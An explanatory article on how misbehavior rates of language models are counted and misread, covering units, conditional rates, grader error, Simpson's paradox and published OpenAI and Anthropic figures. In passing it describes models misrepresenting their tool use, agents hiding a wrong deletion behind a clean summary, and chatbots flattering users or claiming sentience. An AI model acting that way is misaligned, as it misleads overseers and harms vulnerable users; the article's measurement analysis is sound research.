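# Overall and conditional rates of language model misbehavior

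## What is a misbehavior rate a rate of?

A large language model is a program that generates text. Hundreds of millions of people use chat assistants built on these models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Most replies are acceptable, but a model may give out dangerous instructions, agree with a user's delusion, or report work it never did. A misbehavior rate is the share of cases in which a model does something like this. The overall rate covers all cases, while a conditional rate covers only those that meet a stated condition, such as conversations of over 100 turns or conversations with people in crisis. The same model can have an overall rate of one in a thousand and a conditional rate of one in twenty. To compare these rates with each other or with another developer's figures, a reader needs to know what was counted.

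### From context to reply

A model's context is all the text available to it when it begins a reply. From that text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the reply is complete. The model keeps nothing between replies, so the application sends it the conversation so far with each new message. The tenth reply therefore depends on the nine exchanges before it as well as on the latest message. The context usually opens with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions from the developer or the business that runs the product. It can also contain stored notes about the user from earlier conversations and the output of tools such as web search.

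A language model samples its replies at random, so the same context can get a good reply one time and a bad one the next. The model therefore has some probability of misbehaving in each context, and that probability varies from one context to another. A misbehavior rate over many cases is an average across contexts, so it depends on which contexts come up as well as on the model.

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A conversation is one or more turns in a single context, and it may have several hundred. A user-week is one person who used the product at least once in a given seven-day period. OpenAI uses this kind of unit in its published statistics on who uses ChatGPT. An agentic task is a job in which the model takes many actions with tools, such as editing code or running commands, with little human input. A typical agentic task can involve hundreds of tool calls, according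 to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study by OpenAI researchers (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026).

### What counts as a failure

Misbehavior means output, including actions, that breaks the developer's stated rules or plainly harms the user. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories in two classes: disallowed content, such as sexual material, and misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tool use. One category was "calculator hacking", in which a model used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had run a search. This misrepresents what the model did, though it does no obvious harm.

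Developers count different things as misbehavior. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) counted replies that did not fully comply with the company's written guides to desired behavior, so a harmless reply that left out a recommended step could count as a failure. The main measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is narrower, since it depends only on whether the company's safety policies disallow the response or action. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes deliberately conservative grading. Many of the flagged replies about illegal drugs discouraged the user from taking them but failed because they also contained procedural detail.

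When a scale has several levels, someone also has to choose which levels to count. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, rated conversations with Claude for their potential to distort the user's view of reality, on four levels from none to severe. A reply that lets a mistaken statistic pass is mild, and one that confirms a delusion is severe. The same conversations give different rates depending on whether the count includes moderate ratings or only severe ones. Either rate measures potential rather than actual distortion, because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe.

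### One day of traffic, three rates

Every rate needs a numerator (what counts as a failure), a unit (what is being counted) and a population (where the cases come from). The unit matters more than most readers expect. Suppose 10,000 people use a chat assistant in one day and hold 20,000 conversations, with 100,000 turns in all. The model gives 60 bad replies, which fall in 24 conversations with 20 people.

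| Unit | All cases | Cases with a bad reply | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message (one reply each) | 100,000 | 60 | 0.06% |
| Conversation | 20,000 | 24 | 0.12% |
| User | 10,000 | 20 | 0.20% |

The model and the failures are the same in every row, yet the last figure is more than three times the first. The size of the gap depends on how the failures are clustered. An average conversation on this day has 5 turns, and an average failing conversation has 2.5 bad replies, so the rate per conversation is 5 ÷ 2.5 = 2 times the rate per message. If each of the 60 bad replies had gone to a different person, the rates would have been 0.06% per message, 0.30% per conversation and 0.60% per person. If all 60 had come in one very long conversation, they would have been 0.06%, 0.005% and 0.01%. The rate per message is the same in every case, so readers cannot tell from it whether the failures were scattered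 or concentrated in one conversation.

Counting over a longer period raises the per-user rate further. If 25,000 different people use the assistant over a week and 110 of them get at least one bad reply, the rate per user-week is 0.44%. OpenAI's published estimates show the same effect, with possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users active in a given week.

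In agentic work, a misbehavior rate can be measured per action or per task. If a task took 200 actions and each had an independent 0.1% chance of going wrong, about 18% of tasks would contain at least one bad action (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). Real failures are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration, but the same agent could have a rate of one in a thousand per action and nearly one in five per task. The rate also depends on what the grader looks at. In its agentic tests of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI graded the actions as well as the final response, since an agent can delete the wrong file and then write an unobjectionable summary.

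The population is easier to overlook because papers tend to describe it in the methods section. Williams and colleagues used production traffic, meaning real use of released models, but only from ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from outside software and any conversation with an attached file. Their rates best describe this subset of use. Readers cannot tell from such data whether people who choose temporary chats have more troubling conversations than others.

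### How often it arises, and how often the model fails

Suppose that 200 of the day's 20,000 conversations are with someone in acute distress, and that 12 of the 24 failing conversations are among those 200. The prevalence of the situation is 200 in 20,000, or 1%. The conditional rate, the share of these 200 conversations in which the model fails, is 12 in 200, or 6%. The share of all conversations that involve both distress and failure is 12 in 20,000, or 0.06%.

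The last of these is the product of the other two (1% × 6% = 0.06%), so it doesn't determine either one. It would also be 0.06% if the situation were ten times rarer and the model failed 60% of the time, or if the situation were six times as common and the model failed 1% of the time. It can fall because the model has improved or because fewer people in distress are using the model. The overall rate, 0.12%, is a weighted average over all kinds of conversation, so it also includes failures in the other kinds.

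The model fails in 6% of conversations in which a user is in distress, even though such conversations made up half of the day's failures (12 of 24). A user in distress would want to know the 6%, while a developer can use the 50% to decide where to look for failures.

Public discussion often confuses how common vulnerable users are with how often the model responds badly to them. OpenAI has estimated how many users show signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, but those estimates don't measure how ChatGPT replied. Sharma and colleagues rate the user's vulnerability separately from the potential for distortion, so a vulnerable user who gets a good reply counts only toward vulnerability. They found severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300.

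### Three kinds of test

Developers can estimate failure rates from production traffic only after release. Before it, they rely on tests.

A single-turn test sends the model one message with no history and grades the reply. It is cheap to run and easy to repeat, but it cannot detect a failure that takes a long conversation to develop.

A multi-turn test grades the model over a conversation, usually with a second model playing the user. Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which its model behaved appropriately throughout. Its single-turn score is a share of prompts, so the two percentages have different units.

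A replay test, also known as prefilling, gives the model an existing conversation as its history and grades its next reply. The history may come from a random sample of ordinary traffic, as it did for Williams and colleagues, or from a set of difficult cases. Anthropic, for example, replays mental-health conversations that older Claude models sometimes handled badly. This measures whether a newer model can recover, not how often it would go wrong from the start.

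A test score is a conditional rate because it measures how often a model misbehaves on the cases in the test set. It doesn't measure how often such cases arise in use. OpenAI built the main safety tests for GPT-6 Astra around conversations where its existing models were falling short, and it warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average production traffic. A model that fails 10% of the cases in a set like that could have almost any overall failure rate.

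### Errors by the grader

Someone has to decide which replies are bad. When there are many replies to label, the grader is usually another language model that applies written criteria, and people check a sample of its verdicts. People don't always agree with each other either; clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time.

Model graders can err in either direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four of them passed 14 to 32 percentage points more replies than the strictest human rater, a clinician. The comparison covers only 50 replies, and the human raters passed between 52% and 70% of them. The audit in *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) found the opposite tendency in an older grader, Claude Sonnet 3.5. The grader agreed with a human annotator on 95.5% of 855 replies. Of the 114 replies it flagged as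 unsafe, the annotator judged 35, nearly a third, to be safe, while the grader missed only four replies that the annotator judged unsafe.

High agreement and many false flags go together whenever failures are uncommon, because there are so many good replies to flag by mistake. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, set out the arithmetic. A grader's sensitivity, with failures as the thing to detect, is the share of bad cases it catches. Its false-alarm rate is the share of good cases it wrongly flags (its specificity is one minus that). Then, on average:

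flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-alarm rate

The same grader can badly inflate the overall rate and barely change the conditional rate. On the invented day, a grader that catches 90% of failing conversations and wrongly flags 0.5% of good ones would catch about 22 of the 24 failures and add about 100 false alarms. The flagged rate would be 0.61%, about five times the true 0.12%. Among the 200 conversations with people in distress, it would catch about 11 of the 12 failures and add about one false alarm, for a flagged rate of 5.9% against a true 6%. The conditional rate would therefore appear to be less than ten times the overall rate, when it is actually fifty times as high.

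If the grader's error rates are known, the equation can run backwards. Lee and colleagues use a correction that Rogan and Gladen derived in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

With the numbers above, this gives back 0.12%. But the false-alarm rate is hard to estimate precisely enough. A developer who had people check 1,000 good conversations would expect the grader to have flagged five of them, but could easily find three or seven by chance. The corrected overall rate would be 0.34% with three false alarms and below zero with seven. The corrected rate for people in distress would vary only between about 5.8% and 6.2%.

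That stability assumes that the grader errs as often on distressed users as on everyone else, which needs checking. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model graders recognized explicit harms such as violence better than unsafe advice in fields such as finance, and that they judged paraphrases of the same reply inconsistently. The usual summary of a grader's accuracy can also be too coarse. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their grader's ratings fell within one severity level of the human rating, but their headline rates count only "severe" cases, which are one level above "moderate".

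## How can a behavior be rare overall and common in one kind of use?

An overall rate is an average over many kinds of use, and each kind counts in proportion to its share of traffic. If long conversations make up 1% of all conversations, they have only a small effect on the average, even when the model often fails in them. Provided that every conversation falls under exactly one condition:

overall rate = sum over all conditions of (share of traffic × conditional rate)

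Take a million conversations, of which 10,000 are long. The model fails in 0.01% of the short ones and 5% of the long ones.

| Kind of conversation | Number | Conditional rate | Failures | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 990,000 | 0.01% | 99 | 17% |
| Long | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 83% |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.06% | 599 | 100% |

The formula gives (99% × 0.01%) + (1% × 5%) = 0.0599%, or about 0.06%. This is about six times the failure rate for people who only have short conversations (0.01%) and less than one-eightieth of the rate for people who have long ones (5%).

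A low overall rate limits the conditional rate, because the failures under one condition can't outnumber all the failures. The conditional rate is at most the overall rate divided by the condition's share of traffic. If the overall rate is 0.06%, a condition that covers half of traffic can have a rate of at most 0.12%. The limit is 6% for a condition that covers 1% of traffic and 60% for one that covers 0.1%. Under a condition that covers 0.01%, the model could fail every time.

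Real traffic is uneven in the same way. Sharma and colleagues sorted Claude conversations by topic and measured how many had moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The rate was about 8% for relationships and lifestyle, and about 5% each for health and for society and culture. It was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of conversations. At a rate of 1%, software conversations would add 0.4 percentage points to the overall rate. Relationships and lifestyle conversations, at 8%, would add as much with only 5% of traffic.

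That 8% can't be compared directly with the study's best-known figure, the 0.076% of all conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs, because the 8% also includes moderate cases and two more kinds of distortion.

### From a conditional rate to a share of failures

In the worked example, 5% of long conversations fail and 83% of failures come from long conversations. Bayes' rule, which reverses a conditional probability, connects the two figures:

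share of failures from long conversations = (share of traffic that is long × rate in long conversations) ÷ overall rate

That is (1% × 5%) ÷ 0.0599%, or 83%.

People confuse the two percentages because both describe the same 500 failed long conversations. These make up 5% of the 10,000 long conversations and 83% of the 599 failures. Someone who hears that most failures happen in long conversations may conclude that most long conversations fail, although 95% of them don't. Statisticians call this mistake confusion of the inverse.

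A condition is riskier than average if its share of failures is larger than its share of traffic. Long conversations make up 1% of traffic but produce 83% of failures, so their failure rate is about 83 times the average. A large share of failures alone doesn't show that a condition is risky. If short and long conversations failed at the same rate, short ones would still produce 99% of the failures, because they make up 99% of traffic.

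Case collections can cause the same confusion, because researchers choose the cases by their outcome. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, many of them members of a support group. They left out logs with no sign of delusion. In the remaining logs, the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages. That figure describes conversations that people already associated with harm. It can't be used to estimate how likely someone is to be harmed if their chatbot claims to be sentient, because the sample includes nobody who had such conversations and wasn't harmed.

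### How risk accumulates over a conversation

Risk builds up over the turns of a conversation as it does over the actions of an agentic task. If every reply has the same independent chance p of being bad, the chance of at least one bad reply in n turns is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each turn independently has a 0.1% chance of a failure, the chance of at least one failure is about 0.5% in a 5-turn conversation and 18% in a 200-turn conversation. The longer conversation is about 36 times as likely to contain a failure, even though the failure rate per turn stays the same. A higher rate per conversation therefore doesn't by itself show that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on.

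Suppose that the short conversations in the worked example have 5 turns and the long ones have 200. A rate of 0.01% per short conversation is then about 0.002% per turn, and 5% per long conversation is about 0.026% per turn. A long conversation is 500 times as likely as a short one to include a failure, but each of its turns is only about 13 times as likely to fail. The extra turns explain the rest of the gap. The 13-fold difference might arise because safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, or because long conversations involve different people and topics, which would be confounding.

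*TRACE* (2026), a paper on safety in multi-turn conversations, gives two limits on the chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation. Both hold even when failures are not independent. The chance can't exceed the sum of the chances at each turn, so for 200 turns at 0.1% each, it is at most 20%. If the chance of failing is at least p at every turn, given no failure so far, then the chance over n turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

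The grader's errors also accumulate over a long conversation. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, used automatic classifiers to look for emotional cues. For part of the study, the researchers flagged a whole conversation if any message triggered the classifier, and they warn that this can produce extra false positives in long conversations. Under that rule, a classifier that wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies would flag 18% of conversations with 200 good replies.

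### Does the risk per step stay constant?

Researchers have mostly studied this question in agents, where failure usually means getting a task wrong rather than misbehaving, but the statistical problem is the same. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) used data from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. METR defines a task's length as the time a human would need for it. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of task length fitted the data reasonably well. Under that model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of its two-hour tasks.

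A controlled experiment can test whether the risk is constant. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers. At each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. If a model's accuracy stayed at 99% per turn, its chance of having made no mistakes would fall to 50% only after about 69 turns (ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.99).

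Accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, so accumulation could not be the whole explanation. To find the cause, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the start, which suggests that the length of the context also lowered accuracy. It fell further as they planted more errors in the history, except in recent models that reason before answering. Accumulation can't explain the differences between histories, because the experiment measured accuracy at the same turn for each one.

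Comparisons without that control are harder to interpret. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) covers 23,392 attempts at tasks by ten models. One model, Qwen3 30B, completed 75.8% of short tasks. At a constant risk, it should have completed about 33.0% of tasks four times as long (0.758⁴), but it completed 22.2%. The paper concludes that reliability decays faster than a constant risk predicts. The averages across all ten models fit that conclusion poorly, because success fell from 76.3% on short tasks to 50.5% on long ones, while the same rough calculation predicts a fall to about 34%. Long tasks may also differ from short ones in ways other than length.

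Ord later changed position in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepting an analysis by Gus Hamilton which suggested that the risk per unit of task length falls over the course of a task. Hamilton had fitted a curve that allows the risk to rise or fall, and found a falling risk for every model.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that such a curve cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce it. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the original paper.

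The mixture effect can also appear in conversations. Suppose half of a set of conversations carry a constant 1% risk of failure per turn and the other half a constant 0.01%, and an analyst follows each one until its first failure. The average risk is about 0.5% on the first turn. By turn 200, most of the risky conversations have failed and dropped out of the count, and the average risk among the rest is about 0.13%. The average has fallen by almost three quarters, although the risk of each conversation stayed the same. The average could still have fallen if the risk within each conversation had been rising slowly.

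Zhao's remedy is to run each task several times. If an agent nearly always succeeds at some tasks and nearly always fails at others, the tasks differ greatly, and those differences could hide a risk that rises within each task. In one release of METR's data, repeated runs of five frontier models were evidence against a constant or falling average risk. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Both results depend on assumptions that can't be checked with the data, and the first could also arise if human time is a loose measure of how difficult a task is for an AI agent. Zhao concludes that researchers need experiments that observe the same task at several lengths.

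### When a few users have most of the failures

The same failure rate per message can result from failures spread across many users or concentrated among a few. If 10,000 users each receive 200 replies and every reply independently has a 0.1% chance of being bad, about 18% of users get at least one bad reply, and most of those get exactly one. The same number of bad replies could instead go to 100 users, who would get about 20 each.

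A single flattering reply may do little harm, but a chatbot that agrees with the same person for weeks could change what that person believes. In the logs that Moore and colleagues collected, over 80% of the chatbot's messages had markers of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear rather than what is true or good for them. The logs held 391,562 messages, or about 20,600 per person. If about half came from the chatbot, more than 150,000 of its replies had such markers. These replies would make up about 0.016% of a billion replies on a large platform.

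Moore and colleagues chose their participants because of what had happened to them, so we can't use their logs to estimate how common such users are. Phang and colleagues had a broader sample, about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most of the emotional cues that their classifiers looked for, most of these users triggered the classifier rarely, for example in under 1% of their conversations. Users in the top tenth triggered it regularly, and a small number did so in more than half of their conversations. The cues included loneliness in the user and pet names used by the model, so these are not misbehavior rates, but they show how unevenly one kind of use can be distributed, even among heavy users. Phang and colleagues caution that effects on such a small group may not be noticeable in a platform-wide average.

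Clustering can also make the rate per message higher than the rate most users experience, because users who send more messages count for more. Suppose that 990 light users send 10 messages each and get bad replies 0.1% of the time, while 10 heavy users send 1,000 messages each and get bad replies 10% of the time. The rate per message is 5.1%, because the heavy users send just over half of the messages. If each user counts equally, the average is 0.2%. A developer who published only the 5.1% would alarm many people who have little to worry about. Publishing only the 0.2% would hide the heavy users' much higher rate.

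Failures cluster in particular requests as well. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated the chance that a given query would draw a harmful response from a model. Many queries had a small chance that wasn't zero, and much of the risk came from the few with the largest chances. When each query has its own chance of failure, the formula for accumulated risk becomes:

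chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

A person who repeatedly sends the same risky query faces that query's chance of failure each time, not the platform average. If that chance is 1% and the attempts are independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one failure.

### How the overall rate can fall while every conditional rate rises

A change in the mix of traffic can move the overall rate in the opposite direction from every conditional rate. Suppose a developer releases a new model and, over the same period, personal conversations fall from 10% to 5% of traffic.

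| | Old model: share of traffic | Old model: rate | New model: share of traffic | New model: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal conversations | 10% | 8% | 5% | 9% |
| Everything else | 90% | 0.5% | 95% | 0.6% |
| Overall | 100% | 1.25% | 100% | 1.02% |

The new model fails more often than the old one, both in personal conversations and in all others. Yet the overall rate drops from 1.25% to 1.02%, because a smaller share of conversations are now personal, the kind in which both models fail most. A developer who looked only at the overall rate would report an improvement of nearly a fifth.

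This is a case of Simpson's paradox, in which an association in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) traces the idea to papers by Karl Pearson in 1899 and George Udny Yule in 1903. The name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson. Data from early in the Covid-19 pandemic had the same structure as the table. A larger share of people with confirmed infections died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was higher in China. The comparison reversed because the ages of people with confirmed infections were distributed differently in the two countries.

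A reversal like this requires the two models to have different mixes, because if they had the same mix, a model with a higher rate in every category would also have a higher overall rate. Applying both models' conditional rates to one fixed mix corrects for the difference. With the old mix, the new model's overall rate would have been (10% × 9%) + (90% × 0.6%) = 1.44%, which is higher than the old model's 1.25%. Epidemiologists use the same method, called standardization, to compare death rates between populations with different age distributions.

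The uncorrected figure of 1.02% is still accurate. Out of every million conversations, 10,200 now go wrong, down from 12,500. That figure measures how much misbehavior is taking place, but judging whether the model has become safer requires the conditional rates. Standardization also works only for the categories that the analyst chose. For example, if a larger share of "personal conversations" came from people in crisis, that category's rate could rise from 8% to 9% even if the model handled every kind of case exactly as before. The analyst therefore has to judge which conditions to separate, and that choice can change the result.

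The same uncertainty affects a trend that Sharma and colleagues found in conversations that Claude users submitted as feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over that period, particularly after May 2025, around when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have behaved worse, but the people who chose to send feedback may also have changed, or users may have come to trust the model with more personal matters. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any particular model.

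## What do developers' figures from real traffic count?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published figures from real conversations with their chat assistants. OpenAI's best-known figures, from October 2025, count users who may be in trouble, regardless of what ChatGPT said to them. Anthropic's figures from 2026 come closer to measuring how often the assistant fails, but some also depend on how the user behaved.

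### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI estimated how often three kinds of situation arise in ChatGPT.

| Situation | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Signs of suicidal thinking | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
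| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

All six figures measure how common a situation is. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that with 800 million weekly users, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. That many people may need a careful reply each week, but the number who got a bad one could be far smaller.

The rows can't be added together, because one person can show several of these signs. For suicidal thinking, the figure for messages includes implicit signs and thoughts of suicide without a plan, while the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. The share of users who show any sign of suicidal thoughts is therefore probably higher than 0.15%.

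OpenAI warned that false positives make such rare situations hard to count, as they do for rare failures. It had to accept some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI's estimate for messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania is also one in 10,000. At that prevalence, if a classifier caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other messages, more than nine in ten of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI did not give its classifiers' error rates in the post, so readers can't tell whether the true prevalence is higher or lower than the estimate. The company called the analysis initial and said the numbers could change substantially as its definitions and methods improve.

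A more recent OpenAI figure is also a prevalence. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenagers use ChatGPT for over three hours straight, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day. This small group could still account for a large share of use. If 2% of teenagers spent three hours on ChatGPT on an average day, they would contribute 3.6 minutes to a 15-minute average, or about a quarter of teenagers' total time on it.

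### A 65% drop from an unknown level

OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT's replies to users in distress fell short of its guidelines, but it published only the change in that rate. It compared an updated version of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, with the August 2025 version. It estimated that in real traffic, replies that fell short became 65% less common in both difficult mental-health conversations and conversations about suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common where users showed emotional reliance.

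A 65% drop could be from 40% to 14%, or from 1% to 0.35%. About one reply in seven would still fall short in the first case, and about one in 290 in the second. Readers can't tell from the post which is closer to the truth.

The absolute scores in the post come from tests. OpenAI used more than 1,000 conversations for each area and chose them because they were likely to draw bad replies. It warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. ABC7 News appears to have missed that warning in *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, which reports that OpenAI admits ChatGPT fails to direct people to resources such as crisis helplines 9% of the time. That figure probably comes from the suicide and self-harm test, in which 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standard. A reader who applied the 9% to 1.2 million people would conclude that ChatGPT fails 108,000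 suicidal users a week, but OpenAI's data do not support that number.

The relative drops in the tests don't match those in real traffic either:

| Area | Replies falling short in tests, old → new model | Relative drop in tests | Relative drop in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 73% → 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 23% → 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 3% | 94% | about 80% |

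The way OpenAI chose the test cases may explain part of the difference. According to the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI built its new mental-health and emotional-reliance tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal replies. This puts the older model at a disadvantage, because a new model that failed just as often overall, but in different conversations, would still score better on them.

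The definition of failure in these two tests is also unclear. The addendum gives scores of 0.273 and 0.926 for mental health, and 0.507 and 0.976 for emotional reliance. The post gives the same scores without the last digit, so they probably come from the same tests. But in the post, a reply passes if it complies with OpenAI's guides to desired behavior, while in the addendum it only has to avoid content that OpenAI's policies disallow.

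OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations. They found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. The 65% and 80% drops have a different baseline because they compare two versions of GPT-5.

The clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but two people who each called half of the replies undesirable at random would agree 50% of the time. OpenAI described the reliability as "fair". The clinicians disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable, which doesn't affect the estimate of how many users are in distress. It would affect any absolute failure rate, because a strict clinician and a lenient one could get quite different rates from the same replies.

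### From 1.5 million conversations to 0.076%

Sharma and colleagues published absolute rates. They randomly sampled 1,499,397 conversations from a week of consumer Claude use in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. This left 110,233, or about 7%. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments and actions. To protect privacy, the researchers used the ratings and model-written summaries instead of reading the conversations.

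The denominator is the full 1.5 million conversations, so any bad conversation that Haiku removed is counted as if nothing were wrong with it. Sharma and colleagues checked how often this happens using 5,000 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. Haiku removed 11.7% of those that Opus would have rated moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion. If it removed the same share in ordinary traffic, the true rates are about 13% higher than the published ones.

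Anthropic's summary of the study gives the rate of severe cases for each kind of distortion. The paper reports that 7,200 conversations were moderate or severe for beliefs, 7,883 for value judgments and 13,172 for actions. Dividing these counts by the total gives the last column of the table.

| Potential to distort | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% (1 in 1,300) | 0.48% |
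| Value judgments | 0.048% (1 in 2,100) | 0.53% |
| Actions | 0.017% (1 in 6,000) | 0.88% |
| At least one of these | 0.08% to 0.14% | 0.9% to 1.9% |

The bottom row is a range because some conversations count under more than one kind of distortion. The low end is correct if the overlap is as large as possible, and the high end is correct if there is none.

The right overall figure to compare with the 8% for relationships and lifestyle is 0.9% to 1.9%. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle are therefore about four to nine times as likely as the average conversation to have this potential. Comparing the 8% with the 0.076% would wrongly suggest that they are over 100 times as likely.

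The threshold also changes which problem looks most common. Distortion of actions is the rarest kind if only severe cases count, but the most common if moderate ones count too. In a typical moderate case, a user regularly asks Claude what to do and lets it make some significant decisions.

Anthropic's summary puts severe cases at roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 conversations "depending on the domain". The domains are beliefs, values and actions, not conversation topics, so the data don't show that the severe rate is at most 1 in 1,000 in conversations about relationships, for example.

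Software development accounts for about 40% of conversations, education and career for 38%, and business and finance for 26%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so a conversation can evidently have several topics. Multiplying each topic's rate by its share of traffic and adding up the results would therefore count some conversations more than once. The rate for relationships and lifestyle is also approximate, since the paper gives about 8% and the description of the same chart in Anthropic's summary gives about 9.5%.

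The severe rates are less precise than they look. A person checked the grader, Opus, by rating 50 conversations on seven scales, and Opus chose exactly the same level for 74% of the 350 ratings. Opus rated about five times as many conversations moderate as severe for potential to distort beliefs, so if the number it wrongly rated severe equaled 5% of the number it rated moderate, those errors would make up about a quarter of the 0.076% rated severe. Severe conversations wrongly given a lower rating could cancel them out. Sharma and colleagues say their results give a broad picture and should not be read as precise estimates.

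### What the user contributes to the rating

Of the three ratings, the one for beliefs comes closest to measuring misbehavior, because it depends mainly on what Claude wrote. In conversations rated moderate or severe, Claude usually agreed with something the user already believed, often about what another person was thinking or feeling, and rarely fabricated anything outright. The potential for distortion grew over the course of most of these conversations.

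The ratings for value judgments and actions depend more on what the user does. A case is severe if the user systematically hands moral judgments to Claude or leaves many decisions to it. The same advice could therefore get different ratings if one user questioned it and another followed it. The moderate cases for actions include a group of users who had Claude write complete news articles to post on social media, though it is hard to see how these users were led to act against their own values.

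Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that a distortion had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably underestimates, because most people who regret following advice have no reason to say so in the same conversation.

Developers also can't rely on users to report the problem. Among conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was lower when users appeared to have acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. But users who had apparently adopted a false belief still gave a higher share of thumbs up than average, perhaps because they didn't know it was false.

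The same feedback data show the rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues found that the six riskiest topics became more common, but the rate within those topics also rose, so the change in topics can't fully explain the increase. Another possible explanation is that users had fewer basic errors to complain about as Claude improved at ordinary tasks, which left personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback.

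### Vulnerability, attachment, reliance and authority

Opus also rated four things about the user that Sharma and colleagues call amplifying factors, because they expected them to make distortion more likely:

| Factor | What a severe case looks like | Share of conversations that are severe |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | The user is in acute crisis or immediate danger | about 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | The user's sense of identity depends on Claude | 1 in 1,200 |
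| Reliance and dependency | The user can't get through the day without Claude | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | The user submits to Claude as a master or a divine figure | 1 in 3,900 |

Moderate or severe potential for distortion was more common in conversations where a factor was more severe. This pattern was clearest for vulnerability and reliance. Among conversations with that potential, signs of actual distortion were also more common when a factor was more severe, especially for attachment and authority projection.

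It doesn't follow that Claude gives worse replies to vulnerable people. People in crisis may talk more about relationships and health, where rates are higher for everyone. Cause and effect could also be reversed, since a chatbot that agrees with everything a person writes may make that person attached to it.

Part of the association may come from the rating method. The same model rated both the factor and the distortion from the same transcript, and some of the criteria are similar. "You know better than me" is an example of authority projection, and "I only trust your ethical guidance" is an example of severe distortion of value judgments, so a single sentence from the user could raise both ratings. The authority rating also wrongly flagged some users who had told Claude to call *them* "Master".

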